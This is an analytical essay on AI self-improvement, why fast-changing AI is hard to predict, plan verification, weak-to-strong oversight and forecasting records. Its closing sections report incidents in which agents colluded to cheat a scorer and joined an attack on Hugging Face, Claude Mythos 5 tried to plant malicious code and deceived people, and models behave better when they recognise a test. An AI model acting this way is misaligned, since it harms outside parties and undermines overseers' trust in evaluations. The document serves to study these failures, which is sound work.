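This comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded, and most human projects don't produce a method worth publishing. A human research team given the same problem and budget might also have reached only a fraction of the gain. One method is also a small sample. The exaggerated write-ups are perhaps more troubling, because a company that relied on thousands of such agents would need people to spend time checking their claims before it could build on them.

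In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other researchers had addressed in work not yet published. The agents handled all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most tests of automated research are too narrow to reveal this weakness, because they reward progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and much of real research does not consist of such tasks.

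Two rejected studies are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with the failed attempts to design evaluations and with Epoch AI's results on its own staff's work. They are also consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, which is that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers there described "signs of life".

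So the twofold acceleration and the poor results are compatible. A scientist with a very fast assistant can double the laboratory's output even if the assistant would accomplish little in a year of working alone. The limit on the speed-up is then the attention of the people who choose the questions and judge the answers.

### What researchers expected

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, shortly before the acceleration that METR describes. They published the results in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected agents to move gradually from assistants to independent developers of AI, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more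 sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

The company researchers may have known more, since they could see unreleased systems, or they may have chosen their employers because they already believed in rapid progress. Interviews can't separate these explanations. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees also expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at research internal.

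### Does a doubled pace mean more doubling?

METR compared only two periods, so it can't tell whether the doubled rate is a one-time increase or the start of a lasting acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

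In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, because AI is better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. But he has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately, because that depends on what happens after full automation, with computing power held fixed.

He divides the feedback loop into three links. The first, from better models to more research labour, looks much stronger to him than before, which would narrow the gap that Naam sees between today's loop and a self-sustaining one. He sees little change in the second, from more labour to more research. A doubling that came mostly from labour rules out the strictest claims of a computing bottleneck, but computing power could still limit progress later, when labour has grown much more than the supply of chips. The third, from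 more research to better models, may be a little stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from research getting easier.

By his argument, anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration must explain it another way, and the obvious alternative is that each unit of research now yields more progress. That would also strengthen the loop, at the third link instead of the first. A sceptic could still answer that the gains came from a new method, such as reasoning, whose easiest improvements will soon run out.

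Together, the measurements make it likely that AI progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, by a factor of about two at one leading company, and that AI caused much of the acceleration. They don't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because human labour and computing power were both growing throughout.

They also deal almost entirely with software and AI research. None of them tracks how quickly an agent learns a new game, which is where the self-improvement argument begins. In a separate test that comes closer, Epoch AI has models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times and checks whether they improve from one playthrough to the next. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. A person might play a game ten times, so this is a fairer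 measure of sample efficiency than anything in SIMA 2's results.

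## Why a faster learner is harder to predict

The argument's last premise is that people learn to predict an AI system by observing and testing it, which takes time. Writers who doubt that people could predict a very advanced AI often combine two arguments, as Vinge did in 1993. The argument from ability is that nobody can foresee what a much more capable system will do, however long they study it. The argument from speed is that when a system changes quickly, its observers' knowledge goes out of date before they can use it. Only the first applies to a chess program that has stayed the same for ten years, and only the second applies to a mediocre office assistant that its developer retrains every week.

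### Predicting moves and predicting results

Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well by making the predicted moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Once its programmers had made it better at chess than they were, they could no longer foresee its exact moves, though they still knew that it would try to win.

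Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how someone can be confident of an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Suppose Kasparov plays Mr. G, a grandmaster below championship level. An amateur trying to guess the next move can only pick the best one he sees, so he will make the same guess for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win. Most predictions, however, depend on knowing the steps. An astronomer, for example, predicts where the planets will be next year by calculating their positions step by step.

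Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's prediction for the next move is the same for both opponents, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Suppose that on every turn he gives a total probability of 5% to moves that look bad but that he can't rule out. RandomBlue will play at least one of these moves in 87% of 40-move games, which helps the observer win. Deep Blue will usually play one only when it is better than it looks, so the observer's position is then probably worse than he thought.

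### What Yampolskiy proved

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a proof about AI. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
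3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

So no person can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A single wrong prediction is enough to satisfy this conclusion, so someone who foresaw 999 of every 1,000 decisions would not contradict it. The proof doesn't establish how many decisions people would fail to predict, or whether those decisions would be important. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the published version under a title that refers to "Accurately Predicting All Actions". Yampolskiy notes that people could still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

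The second step also assumes that the person has no help. An engineer with a spare copy of a chess program can predict every move by giving the copy the same position, if the program uses no randomness. The engineer and the copy together play as well as the program, but the engineer hasn't become better at chess. Copies are less useful for predicting an agent in the outside world, because the engineer would have to know in advance what situations the agent will meet.

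The proof doesn't extend to safety, because a prediction about safety doesn't have to identify the action. For example, if the surrounding software rejects illegal moves, someone can be certain that a chess program's next move will be legal, but this doesn't help them play chess. Knowing something that all of the program's moves have in common isn't enough to reproduce them, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Similarly, an engineer might know that an agent won't delete a company's backups because it can't access them, without knowing what it will write in its next email.

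This leaves open whether people can predict that a superintelligence will be safe. In the outside world, it is much harder to be sure what a system can't do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. He adds that even a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it can use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. That is far-fetched for a tic-tac-toe program, but it shows that predicting a system's limits depends on having thought of every way around them.

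Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still check particular programs. A programmer who needs a program that eventually stops can write one that obviously does, and reject any that is too hard to analyse. AI developers have less of this freedom, because they train their systems instead of writing them line by line. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes what training produces as "an enormous set of inscrutable numbers".

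Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be made 100% safe, though people can still make it safer. Even this is more than the proof supports, as the example of legal moves shows. Aguirre goes further and asks, "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" Being unable to predict something in detail doesn't usually prevent people from controlling it. A rider can control a horse without knowing where it will put each hoof. Aguirre's other reasons are stronger, especially that a superhuman AI would have goals of its own and every incentive to improve itself.

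Some predictions might hold for any superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestion that economics would help predict how competing superintelligent agents behave, and that their builders' values would shape the world that followed. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen's argument that the laws of physics would let people rule out some outcomes. He then cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of a physical process can be predictable even when nobody can work out its details without following every step.

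### Checking a plan instead of predicting it

People don't have to predict a system's plan if the system must submit it for approval. They only have to judge the plan, which can be much easier than thinking of it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is correct. This difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

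Plans can be easy to check too. In classical planning, a branch of computer science, a plan is a list of actions. The checker confirms that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the goal has been reached by the end. This is quick even for long plans. But *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke et al., 2015) shows that checking can be slow for hierarchical plans, whose steps must also come from breaking larger tasks into smaller ones in permitted ways. Checking these plans is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

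A hospital might allow only standard procedures, many of which share steps or can be done in several ways. A reviewer can easily tell whether someone could carry out a list of 200 steps in order, but may have to try a huge number of ways to divide the list into procedures to find out whether they are all standard. Safety rules often concern how a system reaches its goal, so a plan that obviously works might still be hard to check against them.

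Both kinds of checking assume that the reviewer knows what each action does. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a good solution, because they don't know the facts that make an air conditioner work. A reviewer who didn't know the facts behind a system's plan would have to reject it, test it or trust the system.

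Showing that a plan does no harm is also harder than showing that it works. A single input can prove that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none means ruling out every input. A program that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them a second would take 585 years. Mathematical proofs can avoid testing each input, but they work best on programs designed to be checked.

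Whether people can delegate work to AI depends heavily on how often the work is easy to check. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks this question accounts for most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he describes Christiano as believing that solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make delegation fundamentally workable. Factoring a number fits that view, because anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors, but air conditioners count against it, because buyers can miss serious design flaws. The ease of checking probably varies between kinds of work, so success at delegating one kind would be weak evidence about another.

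Even easy checks take time. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft wrote a new program about every 35 seconds. A person could have understood most of those programs but couldn't have approved each one without greatly slowing the game.

### Outputs that stay surprising

The argument from speed goes back at least to 1960, when the subtitle of Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warned that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". The rate is the real problem only if the programmers could have learned to foresee the strategies with more time. Hughes and colleagues state this condition exactly in their definition of an open-ended system.

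In their definition, a system produces a series of outputs, which could be designs, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first t outputs uses them to predict a later one, number T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for its average over anything random. The system is *novel* to this observer if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

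An observer who stops watching will therefore always have something ahead that is even harder to predict. The system is *learnable* if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. If it is learnable, an observer who keeps watching gets steadily better at predicting any given future output.

The simplest error that meets both conditions is T − t. After seeing 10 outputs, the observer has an error of 5 for the 15th output and 10 for the 20th. After two more outputs, the error for the 15th has fallen to 3.

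Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why novelty and learnability are both necessary. If it shows only static, the viewer soon learns the overall pattern and then sees nothing new, so it is learnable but not novel. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it may stay novel, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go and other board games. At some point in its training, its style becomes so unusual that an average Go player can no longer learn from it, though an expert may still be able to. The observer's memory also matters. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and then more reading no longer makes the next article easier to predict.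 A system can also stop surprising its observers. The novelty of AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, began to level off after about a month of training.

The definition counts t and T in outputs rather than clock time, but how fast observers learn determines how large t is when output T arrives. Suppose a company finishes a new version of its agent every month and outside testers need three months to study one properly. After a year the company is on version 12 and the testers have studied four, so they are eight versions behind. After two years they are 16 behind. By the simple measure T − t, their predictions of the newest version are now twice as bad, even though they learn something about the other versions from each one they study.

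The testers could skip some versions and always start with the newest. That would prevent a backlog, but newer versions would still arrive while they were testing.

### How far observers trail

If a study takes s months and ability doubles every d months, then by the end of the study the newest system is ahead of the one under study by a factor of

2^(s/d)

If a study takes three months and ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reports for time horizons, ability grows by a factor of about 1.8 during the study. Observers who have just finished studying a system that can do ten-hour tasks would face one that can do 18-hour tasks. If ability doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of 8, and the new system could do 80-hour tasks.

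| Length of study | Ability doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 17 months | 5.4 | 26 | About 131,000 |

To keep the factor at 1.8 when ability doubles monthly, observers would have to finish in about 25 days.

Three months is a reasonable figure for a well-placed observer, since METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Academic research is far slower. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the work appeared online. For publications from 2026, the median was 531 days, or about 17 months. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average delay in medicine rose from about four months at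 the start of 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

Some of that rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start of 2023 and no study can lag far behind a model that has just come out. The median delay in *When Technology Outruns Science* has been roughly stable since 2025, but the same delay leaves studies further behind as progress speeds up. During a study that takes 17 months, ability grows by a factor of 5.4 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 26 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

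Researchers often choose models that are already behind, which adds to the lag from slow publication. Gringras (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that, at the time of testing, the median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best model available on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the few papers that give the date of testing, the gap was 3.52 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart.

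The lag calculation assumes that a single number can represent ability. Even if it can, a system that handles tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as hard to predict. Yampolskiy proposes a simple rule that an observer's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system, but offers no data for it. The calculation also assumes that a study takes the same time however capable the system is, but longer tasks take longer to test, while better tools may shorten the rest of the study.

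It also leaves out anything that observers carry over from one system to the next, which helps them predict ability more than conduct. If ability reliably doubles every month, observers can multiply a three-month-old measurement by eight to predict how capable the newest system is without studying it, as long as the trend holds. They have no such rule for conduct. If an agent never concealed a mistake in tests three months ago, they can't use a similar calculation to predict whether its successor will.

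Speed also makes it harder to become good at prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on which experts can be trusted. Weather forecasters do well because they face the same task repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts do worse because each case may be unique and they may never learn the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuition only when they have stable patterns to learn, long practice, and rapid, clear feedback.

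Sotala uses these findings to discuss how an AI might acquire expertise, but they also apply to the people who study AI. Someone who has worked with the same model for two years is in a similar position to the weather forecaster. If a new model that behaves differently arrives every month, the feedback may be just as quick, but the patterns don't last long enough for anyone to learn them.

### Weather and other unpredictable things

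One objection to both arguments is that people already cope with many things they can't predict in detail. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations work fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past records for the same place. Those records are still useful because the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details aren't. One reader of their post replied that people also develop ways of handling whatever weather comes.

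Statistics about an AI system can be useful in the same way. A company that can't predict which of a chatbot's answers will be wrong may still know that about one in a thousand will be, and use that rate to decide which jobs the chatbot is good enough for.

However, Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. An AI that its developer keeps retraining is similar, since an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Rare failures are hard to measure even if the system never changes. A thousand tests without a harmful action are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful actions in a million uses. The rate could be even higher for an agent that behaved well only when it detected a test.

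### Known goals

Another objection is that a system with stable goals will behave predictably however capable it becomes. A chess program, for example, is more certain to win on a faster computer. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains what such a prediction requires. To be confident that a friend will drive him to the airport in time, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

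People could assume that a very capable AI plans well and has the knowledge it needs, so predicting the outcome would depend on knowing its actual goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. The goal would also have to rule out harmful ways of achieving it, as the rules do in chess. Outside chess, Yampolskiy argues, there are infinitely many paths to any desirable outcome, most of them unsafe. An agent that reliably increases a shop's sales might do so by improving the service or by deceiving customers, and someone who knows only its goal can't tell which to expect.

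Observers can try to infer a system's goal from its record. Arbital suggests that if a simple description covers the results of an agent's past actions, people might expect similar results in future even if they can't predict the actions. But a system that changes quickly has a short record, and each round of training could alter its goals. If each new version has a 95% chance of keeping the previous version's goals, the chance that ten successive versions all keep them is about 60%. People would have a decade to notice a change if a new version appeared every year, but only ten months if one appeared every month.

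Some behaviour might be predictable even if nobody knew the goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could work out that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire energy and other resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Knowing this improves foresight, but an AI that gathers resources for an unknown purpose is one of the things people most want to avoid.

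### Observers with AI tools

AI tools could speed up the study of new systems as well as their development. The lag depends only on the ratio of study time to doubling time, so observers would fall no further behind if both shrank by the same proportion. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to one, AI tools would have to make a three-month study 3.6 times as fast to keep the lag from growing.

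Some of the work suits AI well. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if another model points to a possible bug, a person can check that claim much more easily than they could find the bug themselves. The person doesn't need to trust the second model much, since a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it. If that model reports no bugs, however, the person has no specific claim to check and has to trust the model.

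That trust becomes harder to justify as the system under study pulls ahead of the AI that checks it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones, based on games in which one language model tries to evade another's supervision. When the stronger system led by 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rate for oversight was 51.7% if the overseer judged a debate, but only 10% if it had to detect a backdoor, a hidden flaw deliberately put into code. The rates fell further with larger gaps.

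Some parts of a study may also be impossible to speed up, such as watching how thousands of people use a system over several weeks. Suppose one month of a three-month study can't be shortened, and AI does the other two months' work ten times as fast. The study then takes 1.2 months. If ability doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2.3 during the study instead of 8. Even if the AI did its share instantly, ability would still double during the remaining month.

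## How well people have predicted AI so far

AI has improved quickly for several years, and many people have written forecasts about it. These forecasts provide a partial test of the argument's conclusion that people can no longer anticipate systems that improve fast enough. Most are about how capable AI would become, and far fewer are about how it would behave, so the evidence about behavior comes mainly from incidents that surprised the people in charge.

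### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict risks to humanity. Some were subject experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting world events. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

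| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Events that an accurate forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. However, the four results are not independent, because better language models raise all of them together. The forecasting errors are therefore closer to one mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

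The same people were too optimistic about two other technologies, so general pessimism about technology can't explain the error. They thought that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost between $3.50 and $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the formula. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such formulas, so this result is weak evidence about AI in particular.

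The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger forecasting error in biology. In July 2025 it reported that AI had crossed one threshold of dangerous ability early that year. Most of the biosecurity experts in its study had not expected this until 2030, so a government that planned its safeguards around their forecast would have been five years late.

### One year ahead

Forecasters did much better in a survey that asked about the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 people with the actual outcomes.

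| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks some of them relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to disclose high scores that might alarm the public.

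The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. They also expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to be about three times the actual share.

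Most of these people were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, whose worry about training on games is closest to the argument's first two steps, finished third. These self-selected enthusiasts may have been lucky that the year matched their expectations. Still, their results show that fast progress doesn't by itself make test scores impossible to predict a year ahead.

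### The forecasts that 2026 overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom it questions every few months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the institute asked the panel to revisit a question from the first round, held in summer 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compares several of the panel's forecasts, and his own, with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public did worst, and that AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred.

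Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people three hours 80% of the time, as measured by METR. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too early. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

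The people in Epoch AI's analysis predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost perfectly. Todd, who was asked later and was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. Both groups were watching the same fast-moving field, so its speed can't fully explain why the panel did so much worse.

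Todd's explanation of his own errors supports this. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve that test scores follow. He now thinks that on a test like FrontierMath, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

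Another error was about which abilities go together. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Watching the scores more closely would not have corrected that belief, because they measured only the ability to solve problems with known answers.

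Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, so he may be quicker to notice forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress. But he also says most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Nobody can check the longest-range forecasts yet, but their instability is a bad sign. Sarma and colleagues report that in two large surveys of AI researchers, held a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. At least one of those dates must be off by more than six years. Sarma and colleagues add that too few AI forecasts have been settled for anyone to know how much to trust the rest.

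### Go, and the choice of a trend

In 2014, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that pace continued. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol two years later. The trend Bostrom extended was real, but it came from older kinds of programs. DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo by combining search with neural networks.

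More recent statements about games are harder to score because they rarely include dates. In 2022 the MineDojo team called killing the Ender Dragon a moonshot without saying when an agent might do it, and an agent did it four years later. Togelius and his colleagues wrote in 2026 that a language model facing an unfamiliar game would almost certainly fail. They were describing the present. As a forecast, their statement would have been wrong about small puzzle games within months, though it has held up better for large commercial games.

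Forecasting has become a test of AI, and one trend-line prediction of AI's progress on it did well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended a trend line to July 2026, allowed for better software around the models, and predicted that AI would match the top professional forecasters about six months later. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

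Extrapolating another trend from the same contest would have misled people badly. Wilson lists the AI team's average score against the professionals for earlier seasons, where zero means a tie. The score was −11.3 and −8.9 in late 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first half of 2025. Anyone who extended those four results would have expected AI to fall further behind, but the next result listed, for spring 2026, was −1.25. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were close.

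The advice to extend the trend is incomplete. It worked where progress continued in the same way and the forecaster had picked a measure that tracked it. It failed in Go when researchers changed the method, and Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect the most dangerous advances to involve a change of method too.

### Whether the errors have grown

Faster progress makes a forecaster's errors larger even if the forecaster is no less skilled. Suppose ability doubles every d months and people always assume that the doubling time is twice as long. After t months, they will have underestimated ability by a factor of

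2^(t/2d)

If ability doubles every 14 months, forecasters will be off by a factor of about 1.35 after a year. If it doubles every 3.5 months, they will be off by a factor of 3.3. To keep the error at 1.35, they would have to look only three months ahead instead of twelve. On this reasoning, a speed-up shortens the period over which a forecast is useful but doesn't eliminate it.

There are too few forecasts, and their questions differ too much, to show whether errors have grown in this way. Errors were large even when AI was progressing more slowly. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was far too early. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries now looks far too late. Older forecasts were wrong in both directions, while recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low, and forecasters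 can correct for an error that stays in the same direction.

If people keep correcting for past errors, their forecasts of AI's abilities might stay useful even if progress speeds up. So the evidence that rapid self-improvement would outrun people's ability to predict what AI can do is fairly weak. But none of the forecasts so far covered what a system would choose to do when nobody was watching it.

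### The OpenAI agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI had given them the simple goal of completing their tasks. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents used their makeshift message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

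Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it could tell how they had got their answers. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. An observer might have guessed instead that they wanted the answers to their tasks. To foresee the reason they gave, someone would have had to predict their mistaken belief as well as their goal.

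The investigators found few signs that the agents meant to deceive people. The agents tried to deceive the scorer instead, so a test for whether a model lies to its users might not have detected anything unusual.

According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before July. This was a smaller version of what came later. Christiano and Narayanan expect weaker signs of this kind to precede serious trouble, and in this case they did, but the attack still happened.

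The investigation covered only one week of activity and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. A single incident also cannot show how often agents would behave this way under ordinary conditions.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived people in the attempt. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

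The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. It writes that Mythos 5 misbehaved "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds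 that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

The model's answers were correct, so it had the relevant knowledge, but they did not predict what it would do during the task. This is evidence against relying on interviews to predict a model's behavior. People also fail to act on what they say they believe, but an employer can usually check references and watch a new employee for months.

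### Why a good test result may not predict good behaviour

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. If the runs had been independent, ten of them would have had a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. A small, closely watched trial in this setting would therefore probably have caught it.

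In other settings, Claude models extremely rarely got into real systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. That is about one case per 120 million records, but in most of those records the model had no opportunity to get into a real system. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four cases, or one per 47,000 records.

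These figures involve different models and different kinds of misconduct, so they do not measure one underlying rate. They show how much an estimate depends on which situations are included. An average over ordinary use is a poor guide to how an agent behaves with a hard task, open internet access and no filters. Anthropic also used Claude to review the records its first scan had flagged, so the low count depends partly on how well Claude judges other versions of itself.

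UK AISI considers testing whether a model will misbehave a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. Solving a difficult problem once is enough to show that a model can do it, but behaving well in one test doesn't show that it will behave well at other times.

Some models now state during a test that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an older model attacks in 20% of test runs and a newer one in 5%. The newer model may be no safer when it doesn't recognise the test. If it recognises the test in three-quarters of the runs and never attacks in those, it must attack in 20% of the remaining quarter, the same rate as the older model.

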